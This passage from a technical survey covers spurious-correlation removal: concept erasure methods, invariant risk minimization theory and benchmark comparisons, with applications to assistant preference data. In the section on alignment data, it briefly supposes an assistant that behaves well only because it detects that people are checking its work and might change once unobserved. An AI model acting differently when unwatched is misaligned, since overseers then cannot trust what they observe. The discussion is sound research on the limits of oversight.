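In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) address accidental overlap with a method called joint subspace estimation (JSE). JSE fits two linear classifiers at once, one for the spurious concept and one for the task, and forces their directions to be perpendicular. The task classifier then tends to take the directions that work well for the task, which keeps them out of the concept's subspace.

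JSE repeats this to find further directions, and it removes a direction only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the concept better than always guessing the most common answer would, and better than it predicts the task. INLP uses only the first test. Both JSE tests give equal weight to the four combinations of concept and task label, because otherwise the examples where the two match would dominate the result.

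Holstege and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In Waterbirds, which has images of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious concept is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious concept is the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and the spurious concept is an added "!!". The concept matched the label 90% of the time in the training data and was unrelated to it in the test data.

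The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the combinations of label and concept. After each erasure, a new linear classifier learned the task from the edited representations.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |
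| Group-weighted training | 87.6% | 77.9% | 68.8% |

On Waterbirds, LEACE did worse than no erasure. The errors follow the pattern of the six people above. Plain training was least accurate for birds on the wrong background, such as waterbirds on land (73%). After LEACE, accuracy was highest for waterbirds on land (95%) and lowest for landbirds on land (61%). The classifier had evidently begun to treat a land background as evidence for a waterbird.

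JSE largely avoided this on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, it beat plain training but not LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the language model's representations of the two concepts overlap there, which would violate the assumption that they are perpendicular. JSE also passed a version of Kumar and colleagues' test. When applied to a language model that had never learned to use the "!!", it was the only erasure method compared that did not reduce accuracy.

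The last row of the table weakens the case for erasure in general. Group-weighted training leaves the representation alone and samples the four groups equally when it refits the final classifier. It uses the same labels as JSE, and it did about as well on Waterbirds and better on the other two datasets. When the training correlation rose to 95%, it beat JSE by 3 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA. JSE did slightly better on both image datasets when only 500 images had concept labels. Holstege and colleagues present JSE mainly as a way to control and understand which features a model uses. For someone who only wants good behavior in new conditions, weighting the groups is the simpler choice.

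JSE also has to give up the guarantee of linear guardedness. If birds match their backgrounds 90% of the time, anyone who can recognize the bird can guess the background with 90% accuracy. An eraser that keeps the guarantee on those data must therefore distort the representation's information about the bird. Fitting the eraser to a sample in which birds and backgrounds are independent could avoid this conflict, but selecting that sample requires the same labels that group-weighted training uses.

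### Keeping the covariance with the task

SPLINCE keeps the guarantee and tries to limit the damage in another way. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the smallest linear edit P that meets two conditions:

P·Cov(x, z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y),

where x is the representation, z the concept and y the task label. The first condition is the one LEACE imposes. The second requires the representation to covary with the task label exactly as it did before.

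In the two-dimensional example used earlier to explain LEACE, the concept covaries only with x₁. Suppose the task label covaries equally with x₁ and x₂. The three methods then give:

| Method | Edited version of (x₁, x₂) | The point (2, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 1) |
| LEACE | (0.5·x₂, x₂) | (0.5, 1) |
| SPLINCE | (x₂, x₂) | (1, 1) |

All three results depend only on x₂, so a linear classifier refitted on any of them can adjust its weights to compensate for the different scaling and will make the same predictions. The SPLINCE paper proves more generally that any two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions after refitting, provided that the loss has a unique minimum and training adds no penalty on large weights. The loss of task information then depends only on which directions the eraser removes. If the last layer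 is refitted, SPLINCE therefore cannot undo the damage LEACE did to the Waterbirds classifier, but JSE can help because it removes different directions.

The choice of projection matters when the later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model. A frozen layer that adds the two coordinates would output 1, 1.5 or 2 for the point in the table, depending on the method. The choice can also matter when refitting penalizes large weights, because some scalings need larger weights than others.

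In one experiment, the task was to tell professors' biographies from others after erasing gender. When gender matched the label 90% of the time, LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared covariance with the label, while SPLINCE preserved all of it. With a penalized refit, SPLINCE had better average and worst-group accuracy on test data where gender and the label were uncorrelated. Its advantage grew with the strength of the correlation in training and shrank toward zero as the penalty did. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less tightly linked, SPLINCE and LEACE had nearly the same accuracy, about 81%, even without refitting.

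Some professions suggest a gender by stereotype ("plumber") and others by definition ("waitress"). Holstege and colleagues wanted to remove the stereotype's effect on how frozen Llama models choose between "he" and "she", while keeping the definition's effect. They fitted the edits on 219 professions and tested them on 101 others, using the same sentence templates for both. In Llama 2 7B, one unit of stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. LEACE cut this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79, so both removed most of the effect. The corresponding factor for the definition started at 15.7, fell to 12.1 with LEACE and rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE.

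If the aim is to keep factual gender, a rise is better than a loss, but SPLINCE still changed the model's behavior in an unintended way. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers instead of one, the factor reached 78.2. Evidently, preserving a covariance does not ensure that later layers use it as they did before. They acknowledge that the second condition can force large changes to the representation. On another test of gender stereotypes, SPLINCE did worse as they applied it to more layers.

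### A case with little overlap

Erasure is easier when the concept is irrelevant to the task and the later steps cannot readjust. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies *document embeddings*, representations of texts that researchers use to search and sort large collections. Two texts on the same subject should lie close together, but their source or language can affect the distance between them more than their subject does. If a political scientist pools senators' tweets with summaries of bills and groups them by similarity, some groups will contain mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries.

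Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase information about a text's source or language from its embedding. In one comparison, they sorted newspaper articles and bill summaries into 21 groups and measured purity, which is high when each group contains texts on a single policy topic. Erasure raised purity for all ten embedding models, in the best case from 0.38 to 0.55. In another comparison, of executive orders and newspaper articles, one model's purity rose only from 0.289 to 0.290.

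Erasure improved search across languages far more. In one multilingual test, a document's counterpart in another language was the first result 18% of the time before erasure and 83% afterward. The conditions for erasure were close to ideal in this test. Some of the texts were summaries of Swiss court cases that exist in German, French and Italian, so the language reveals little about the content. Language also accounted for most of the largest pattern of variation in the embeddings. Finally, search compares the embeddings directly, without a trained classifier that could pick up what the eraser left behind.

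Fan and colleagues fitted each eraser to the same pool of documents that they then searched or sorted, without telling it which documents belonged together. The improvements are therefore evidence about known collections, which are often all that a researcher needs to work with. To look for side effects, they also applied the fitted erasers to datasets and tasks from a standard retrieval benchmark that were not used in the fitting, and found no loss of performance. This shows that the edit did little damage on new texts, but not whether it also removes the source or language from texts unlike those in the original pool.

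## What does the theory of invariance learning promise?

An eraser needs examples labeled with the spurious concept, so developers have to know in advance which concept to remove. Invariance learning is meant to work without that knowledge. Developers sort the training data into *environments*, subsets gathered under different conditions, such as different hospitals, years or groups of users. A property whose link to the label changes between environments is probably spurious, and one whose link stays the same may be a core feature.

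In the worked example with the assistant's answers, agreement with the user matched the rater's label 85% of the time. Suppose this is the average of two equally large environments, and that agreement matches the label 80% of the time among new users and 90% among regular users, while accuracy matches it 75% of the time in both. After seeing an agreeing answer, a model should give the label "good" an 80% chance for new users and a 90% chance for regular users. The best rule based on agreement therefore differs between the two environments, while the best rule based on accuracy is the same in both.

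### The objective and its penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective called *invariant risk minimization* (IRM). It divides the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that makes a prediction from it. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimize

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

on the condition that in every training environment, no other classifier using Φ would have a lower loss than w.

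Minimizing the sum alone is ordinary training. The condition excludes agreement because, if Φ contains agreement, the best classifier for new users differs from the best one for regular users, so no w satisfies the condition.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead. It multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how quickly each environment's loss would change if w moved:

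Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

A slope of zero means that making all the outputs slightly more or less confident would not lower the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the example, we can code the label and both properties as +1 or −1 and use the loss ½(output − label)². A model that outputs c for agreeing answers and −c for the rest then has a slope of c(c − 0.6) among new users and c(c − 0.8) among regular users. The 0.6 and 0.8 are the correlations between agreement and the label, which correspond to match rates of 80% and 90%. Both slopes are zero only if c = 0, and that model outputs 0 for every answer. A model that uses accuracy instead has a slope of c(c − 0.5) in both environments, so it has no penalty at c = 0.5.

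The penalty must also be strong enough. If a model could use only agreement, plain training would set c to 0.7, which gives slopes of 0.07 and −0.07. These slopes are so small that λ must exceed about 24.5 for the accuracy rule to have the lower total.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which has the same numbers as this example. They gave images of handwritten digits one label for 0–4 and another for 5–9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. Finally, they colored each image red or green. The color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

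| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

This is a reversed-cue test, and IRM came within about six points of a model that never saw color, although nobody had identified color as the cue. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the comparison favored IRM, because the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by their results on the test environment. They repeated the experiment with random settings and a squared loss. IRM still clearly beat plain training in test loss, but a developer who chose among the IRM models using only the training environments would have picked one that did worse on the test than always outputting zero.

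Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, for linear representations, a predictor that is invariant across enough sufficiently different training environments is invariant across all environments. The number of environments required grows with the number of input dimensions, though two were often enough in their experiments. They tried to prove a similar result for nonlinear models but could not.

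### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper result on how many environments IRM needs. In its model, the core features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the averages of the spurious features depend on both the label and the environment. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment, so sampling error cannot cause failure. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the ideal predictor only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

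Unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose two spurious features of an answer, agreement and length, are each scored on a numerical scale. Good answers average +1 on agreement and +3 on length among new users, and +3 and +1 among regular users. Bad answers have the opposite averages, and the random variation is the same everywhere. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum averages +4 for good answers in both groups, so a predictor that uses the sum meets IRM's condition. If good answers in a later group averaged −3 and −1, their sum would average −4, and the predictor would tend to label them bad. A third training environment where good answers averaged +1 on both features would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two features is equally predictive in all three environments.

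With too few environments, such a combination exists whenever the environments' averages are linearly independent. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only spurious features can have a lower training error than the ideal predictor, in which case minimizing the loss favors the spurious predictor. Most dimensions of a language model's representation are probably irrelevant to any given task, but nobody knows how many spurious directions remain.

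For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant during training but can fail on test data. They drew a ball around each training environment's average in the space of spurious features, large enough to hold nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only core features inside the balls and behaves like a model trained the ordinary way outside them. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. In a test environment far from the training ones, almost every input falls outside the balls, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

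This proves that a low penalty does not guarantee good behavior far from the training data, but not that ordinary training would find such a strange predictor. A nonlinear network trained on two Colored MNIST environments did transfer to a reversed correlation, which is mild evidence that training can avoid such predictors.

### When the practical penalty permits the wrong predictor

IRMv1 can also fail where exact IRM succeeds. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no features, as in the worked example, but changed the numbers so that the core feature became the better predictor. In that example's terms, accuracy matches the label 90% of the time, while agreement matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. They solved each objective exactly, with the IRMv1 penalty as strong as possible, and calculated the squared loss after agreement's match rate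 fell to 10%.

| Objective | Output for an accurate answer that agrees | Output for an accurate answer that disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Plain training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

All three give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence, but IRMv1 depends on agreement the most. Its penalty checks one average slope per environment, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Here the model is slightly too confident when accuracy and agreement point to the same answer and not confident enough when they conflict. Exact IRM would detect both errors because it compares the environments separately at each value of the output.

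Adding more environments of the same kind would not help, because IRMv1 keeps the same solution as long as agreement matches the label more than 72% of the time in each one. But in trained neural networks, the failure was milder than the calculation suggests, and IRMv1 and plain training had about the same test loss.

Exact IRM can fail too, because the data from real environments are noisy samples. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which a stable rule exists and shifted the match rates by at most half a percentage point, roughly as sampling would. When they required a slope of exactly zero in every environment, the only solution was to output zero for every input. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to exclude the spurious feature but weak enough to tolerate noise, and there is no known principle for setting it.

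### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, including mislabeled ones. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona et al., 2022) proved that this alone can prevent a model from becoming invariant. The proof covers linear classifiers in two known environments, with many more dimensions than examples. For certain strengths of the core and spurious signals, any learning rule that fits the training data perfectly with some margin will, with 99% probability, have an error of at least 50% in its worst environment.

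In this setting, a classifier that uses only core features can fit the data perfectly, but no method can pick it out from the many others that fit equally well. To fit every example from the larger environment, a rule has to give those examples a certain amount of weight, which brings in the spurious direction they share.

Wald and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting training into two stages. The first stage uses half of the data to train one classifier per environment. The second uses the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers' outputs, requiring that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. The second stage has only two weights to fit, so it cannot memorize the data. In the setting where perfect fitting fails, this procedure can reach an error as low as desired.

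In their simulations, as the theory predicted, the DomainBed benchmark suite's versions of IRM and four other methods beat plain training in low dimensions but lost the advantage once they fitted the data perfectly. On Waterbirds, a penalty on the difference in error rates between backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every example. With the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

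How far this applies to language models depends on their training. Many passes over a small fine-tuning set can produce a near-perfect fit. But a reward model trained briefly on noisy human comparisons will usually get some of them wrong, and then the theorem does not apply.

### Data without environment labels

All of these results assume that the developer knows which environment each example came from. Several methods try to infer the environments from pooled data instead. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, and their counterexample uses the numbers of the worked example. Consider two accounts of how the data arose:

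- Accuracy is stable, matching the label 75% of the time in both environments. Agreement matches it 80% of the time among new users and 90% among regular users.
- Agreement is stable, matching the label 85% of the time in both. Accuracy matches it 80% of the time among new users and 70% among regular users.

Once the two groups are pooled, both accounts give identical data, with the same shares as the training data in the worked example. No algorithm can determine from those shares which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that every pooled dataset has this ambiguity.

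They demonstrated it with a second version of Colored MNIST, in which color is the stable feature and the label's link to shape varies. One of the methods they tested, EIIL, infers the environments from the errors of a model trained in the standard way. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is stable | Color is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
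| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well on the original version because it assumes that a plainly trained model relies on the spurious feature. When that assumption is wrong, EIIL discards the feature it should have kept. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports a similar failure on graph data (networks of connected nodes), where two methods that infer environments did worse than plain training.

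Side information can take the place of environment labels. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses a variable recorded with each example, such as its date or location, to split the data. They prove that it finds the stable features if the variable meets two conditions, and that it fails otherwise:

1. Once the core features are known, the variable says nothing more about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some split based on the variable changes that feature's link to the label.

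In one experiment, models learned to recognize smiling faces, with gender as the spurious concept. Plain training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN did no better with one annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but it reached 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, with environments based on gender itself, reached 75.0%. When models classified land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate as the side variable, probably because climate directly helps to predict land cover and so violates the first condition.

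### How different the environments must be

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask how much data invariance learning needs. They define a diversity parameter γ, which measures how much the spurious features' averages differ between environments once the core features are held fixed. In a linear model, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

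k(d − k) / (E·γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and E the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the data needed, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. A few very different environments are therefore worth more than many similar ones. If the spurious links are the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

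The formula also requires the environments to vary every spurious direction. In this model, that takes more environments than spurious dimensions, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' result.

Even good data may not be enough if the search takes too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a reasonable amount of data, but any fast algorithm for them would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. This worry is less pressing than low diversity because the assumption does not follow from established results and the problems are worst cases.

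Their experiments only partly support the diversity result. On synthetic data, the method identified 20% of the core features at γ = 0.1 and 100% at γ = 0.6. On Waterbirds, moving from low to high diversity raised worst-group accuracy from 74% to 86% for IRM, but also from 68% to 84% for plain training. The high-diversity setting removed the bias that the environments shared, which would help almost any method. On Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 7 points higher than plain training's even at zero diversity. The environments then contain no information about which feature is stable, so some of IRM's advantage there must come from something other than diversity.

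Core features can also be more common in some environments than in others. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason et al., 2024) gives the example of smoking, which might predict lung cancer equally well at every hospital even if some hospitals have many more smokers. Methods that require equal losses across environments can then reject the right predictor because one hospital has more of the difficult cases. The paper reweights the examples to correct for this. Its guarantee holds for linear regression and again requires more environments than spurious dimensions.

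### Counterfactual invariance

If the developer can name the cue, there is another option, which requires predictions to stay the same when the cue changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the cue had had the value z and all else had been equal. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* if

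f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. Testing this directly requires edited copies of the inputs, which are hard to produce for text, and an incomplete set of edits can leave other traces of the cue. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy on ordinary data with labels for the cue. The right condition depends on the causal direction:

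- **The label causes the text.** A critic decides on a rating and then writes a film review to explain it. Predictions should be independent of the cue *among examples with the same label*.
- **The text causes the label.** Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. If a hidden common cause links the cue to the votes, predictions should be independent of the cue *outright*. If the link arises only from how the data were selected, and is purely spurious, the condition is the same as for film reviews.

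The wrong condition can do real harm. Suppose the cue is genre, and there are 100 reviews of comedies, 80 of them favorable, and 100 reviews of horror films, 20 of them favorable. The wording makes each critic's opinion clear, so a model can classify all 200 reviews correctly without using genre.

That model predicts "favorable" 80 times for comedies and 20 times for horror films, so its predictions are not unconditionally independent of genre. To satisfy that condition, a model would have to predict "favorable" equally often for both genres, and would then get at least 60 of the 200 reviews wrong. It would also have to use genre to decide which correct answers to give up, so a penalty meant to stop the model from using genre would push it to do so.

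In the other causal direction, the mistake is to compare only examples with the same label. Suppose that all book reviews are positive, all shoe reviews are negative, and half of each are detailed. Shoppers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Sentiment is the spurious cue, and a good predictor would use only detail. It would predict "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so its predictions would be independent of sentiment overall. But among the reviews voted helpful, all of the negative ones are detailed and only half of the positive ones are. Comparing only reviews with the same label would therefore penalize the good predictor.

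Veitch and colleagues saw similar effects in experiments with BERT. On product reviews where the label caused the text, the penalty enforcing outright independence made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On MultiNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit an assigned label, the same-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, while the outright-independence penalty did no better than training without a penalty.

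They also proved that the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data remains the best one after a shift, as long as the causal structure and the frequency of each label stay the same and only the noncausal link between cue and label changes. If a hidden common cause is involved, this guarantee needs further assumptions. But the two independence conditions are necessary, not sufficient, for counterfactual invariance, so a model can satisfy the right one and still react to the cue on individual inputs.

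With human preference data, raters read a response and then judge it, so the text causes the label. This suggests making the reward unconditionally independent of whether the response agrees with the user. But the theory also assumes that the parts of the text unaffected by the cue are statistically independent of it. Accuracy and agreement are correlated when users are usually right, so a reward model forced to be independent of agreement would lose some information about accuracy. Synthetic data can have the opposite causal direction, for example when a language model is told to write sycophantic or honest replies. A single penalty may therefore not suit a causal reward model trained on both kinds of data.

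### Which assumptions could hold for alignment data?

These theorems are about classifiers in general, so applying them to the training of assistants takes some guesswork. Environment labels are probably the easiest requirement to meet. Developers seldom sort preference data into environments, but they often know the date, topic, language or rater, and could use these as side information. The rater's identity is a risky choice. Some raters are stricter than others, so the rater's identity would predict the label even after the accuracy of the answer is known, which violates ZIN's first condition.

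It is harder to ensure that the stable features are the ones developers want. If every group of raters likes agreement equally, its link to the label is stable, and invariance learning has no basis for discarding it. Accuracy may look unstable. If ordinary raters label accurate answers "good" 75% of the time, and experts, who catch more errors, do so 90% of the time, IRM's penalty will count against accuracy.

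Developers could create diversity on purpose, for instance by collecting conversations in which the user is wrong. But they would first have to suspect that agreement is a spurious cue, and they could then simply give those conversations more weight. This would resemble the group-weighted training that matched or beat erasure in Holstege and colleagues' tests. The distinctive promise of invariance learning is that it can remove cues nobody has thought of, but only if their links to the label happen to vary in the training data.

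Some of the cues that people worry about most may not vary at all across training environments. Suppose an assistant behaves well because it can tell that people are checking its work. If they always check it during training, the environments have no diversity in this cue, so no invariance penalty can detect that the assistant relies on it.

Kamath and colleagues show that whether what holds across many training environments also holds in new ones depends on how the new environments relate to the known ones. If the data distribution varies *analytically* with the conditions, so that its behavior over a small range determines its behavior everywhere, then two training environments are almost always enough for exact IRM in their setting. If it varies continuously but its behavior within the training range doesn't determine its behavior outside it, even infinitely many training environments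 can fail to reveal which predictors are invariant. A model's behavior could change abruptly in this way once nobody is checking, and data gathered under supervision cannot rule that out.

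## Why did invariance methods fail to beat plain training on benchmarks?

Before relying on invariance learning, developers need to know how well it works on data that wasn't designed to suit it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight methods with plain training under identical conditions, and none beat it by more than one percentage point on average. Later comparisons mostly had similar results. The reason is less clear. The methods may be weak, in which case better ones might succeed. Or a model may be able to do well on the benchmarks while relying on spurious concepts, in which case the comparison provides little evidence about methods for removing them.

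### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed from seven image datasets, each divided into environments. They trained models on all but one of a dataset's environments and tested them on the remaining one. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. Rotated MNIST's environments show digits at different angles. In the other five (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet), the environments differ in style, source or place. For example, PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations. Most of the seven datasets test how models perform in a new setting, and only Colored MNIST reverses a known cue.

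Besides IRM, the alternatives to plain training were:

- Group DRO, which gives more weight to environments where the loss is higher.
- Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different environments.
- MLDG, which rehearses a change of environment during training.
- CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN, which push the representations to have the same distribution in every environment. C-DANN does this separately for each label.

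Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method equally, trying 20 random combinations of settings per test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The study compared three ways of choosing among the 20 models. *Training-environment selection* picks the model with the highest accuracy on data held back from the training environments. *Leave-one-out selection* omits each training environment in turn, trains on the others, and picks the settings that do best on the omitted ones. *Test-environment selection* uses data held back from the test environment. A developer couldn't do this in practice, but it suggests how much a better selection method might help. The table shows accuracy in the test environment, averaged over the seven datasets.

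| Method | Training-environment selection | Leave-one-out selection | Test-environment selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

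With training-environment selection, most differences on individual datasets were also small. The largest were on DomainNet, where plain training reached 41.2%, IRM 35.7%, and group DRO 33.7%.

Earlier papers had probably compared their methods with weak versions of plain training. Plain training in DomainBed beat the best published result by 0.8 to 2 points on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning, more training data in one case, and heavy data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recolored copies of the images. They consider augmentation a form of feature removal, since it makes a model less sensitive to whatever differs between the copies. Other methods might also gain from these improvements.

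### Choosing a model without test data

IRM had a large advantage in one part of the study. On Colored MNIST with test-environment selection, it reached 70.2%, while plain training reached 58.5%. The advantage disappeared with training-environment selection, where IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%.

Color matches the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time in the three environments, and each serves once as the test set while the other two are used for training. When the 10% environment is in the training data, color is nearly useless over the pooled examples, so the best rule uses shape and is right 75% of the time. When the 10% environment is the test set, the best rule in training uses color, and it is right only 10% of the time at test. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is about 53, close to what both plain training and IRM scored. IRM apparently did not prevent the model from relying on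 color when the 10% environment was the test set.

The 20 IRM models must have included better ones, because test-environment selection found them. Accuracy in the training environments could not identify them because it favors color, just as it favored agreement in the worked example, so selecting models by it cancels the effect of the penalty.

Leave-one-out selection tests each candidate in an environment it has not seen. Colored MNIST has only two training environments in each test, so omitting one leaves IRM with a single environment and no differences to learn from. With this selection method, IRM scored 36.3% and plain training scored 34.2%.

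Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to select a model. Any selection rule assumes something about how the test environment relates to the training environments, and nobody can check that assumption with training data alone.

### WILDS and hospital data

DomainBed's images don't closely resemble the data used in practice. WILDS, a benchmark Koh and colleagues released in 2021, has datasets from areas such as satellite imagery, cancer pathology and molecular chemistry. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither IRM nor CORAL did better than plain training on any of the seven datasets in the original WILDS study. Both were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than plain training at identifying tumors.

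Zhang and colleagues then compared plain training with seven alternatives on medical data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In one task, models were trained to detect eight findings in chest X-rays from American hospitals and then tested on X-rays from a hospital abroad. Plain training scored 0.862 and the alternatives between 0.794 and 0.857. On pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and plain training 0.718, but plain training's score varied by about 0.05 between runs.

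The other task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Plain training did as well in the test region as a model that had seen data from every region, so the test region hardly differed from the training regions. Strengthening the invariance penalty only lowered performance.

Zhang and colleagues created a real shift by adding a cue to the patient records. The cue was a copy of the label that was wrong 0%, 10% and 20% of the time in the three training regions and 90% of the time in the test region. A model that was not given the cue scored about 0.88.

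| How the researchers selected the model | Plain training | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy in the training regions | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| By accuracy where the cue was wrong half the time | 0.678 | 0.733 |

The selection criterion in both rows was AUROC, a metric similar to accuracy. Better selection alone raised plain training's score by 0.37, about four times the gain from switching to the best method under the original selection rule. When the cue was less reliable in training, the methods' advantage shrank or vanished.

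### Weak methods or missing information?

The results with the planted cue are evidence that the methods are weak. The cue was strong and its reliability varied between environments, yet every method still did far worse than a model that had never seen it. There are theoretical reasons to expect such failures, including loopholes in IRM's practical penalty and the effect of fitting the training data perfectly.

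Group DRO did worse than plain training in DomainBed, where its groups were the environments, but it beats plain training on Waterbirds, where researchers define the groups by bird type and background together. These groups separate the examples that follow the spurious correlation from those that don't. With them, Group DRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 74.9% for plain training.

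DomainBed's environments may contain little of the information that invariance methods need. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters how the images look but probably not the link between image and label. A model trained on photographs may fail on sketches because it has never seen a sketch, even if no cue's link to the label has reversed. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation. Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly fit the conditions of their diversity theory, described earlier, because the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, while the shifts in DomainBed are subtle and involve many dimensions.

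IRM's advantage over plain training can be small even in a favorable case. In one Colored MNIST experiment with 500 training examples, IRM reached 72% accuracy and plain training reached 69%. With 2,000 examples, IRM reached 91%, plain training 90%, and a model trained on gray images 93%.

### What plain training already learns

A model can behave as if it had learned only the spurious concept even when it has also learned the core features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then tested them on the same birds against a plain gray background.

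| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network had never been shown a bird on the wrong background, yet it recognized birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which surely helped. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks without pretraining, using images that stack an easy picture above a harder one. When the easy picture always matched the label, the network relied on it entirely and scored 0% in the worst group. A new linear classifier could still recover the harder picture's class from the network's representations if that picture was a digit or a piece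 of clothing. It could not reliably do this for cars and trucks, which are harder to learn.

This suggests a remedy that takes little compute, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which refits only the last layer of a plainly trained network on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The group-weighted training that matched or beat erasure in Holstege and colleagues' tests also refits only the last layer.

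The next table compares worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. CivilComments is the only one not introduced earlier. Its task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious cues are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. JTT (Just Train Twice) uses one model to find examples that break the spurious link, then gives those examples more weight when training a second model.

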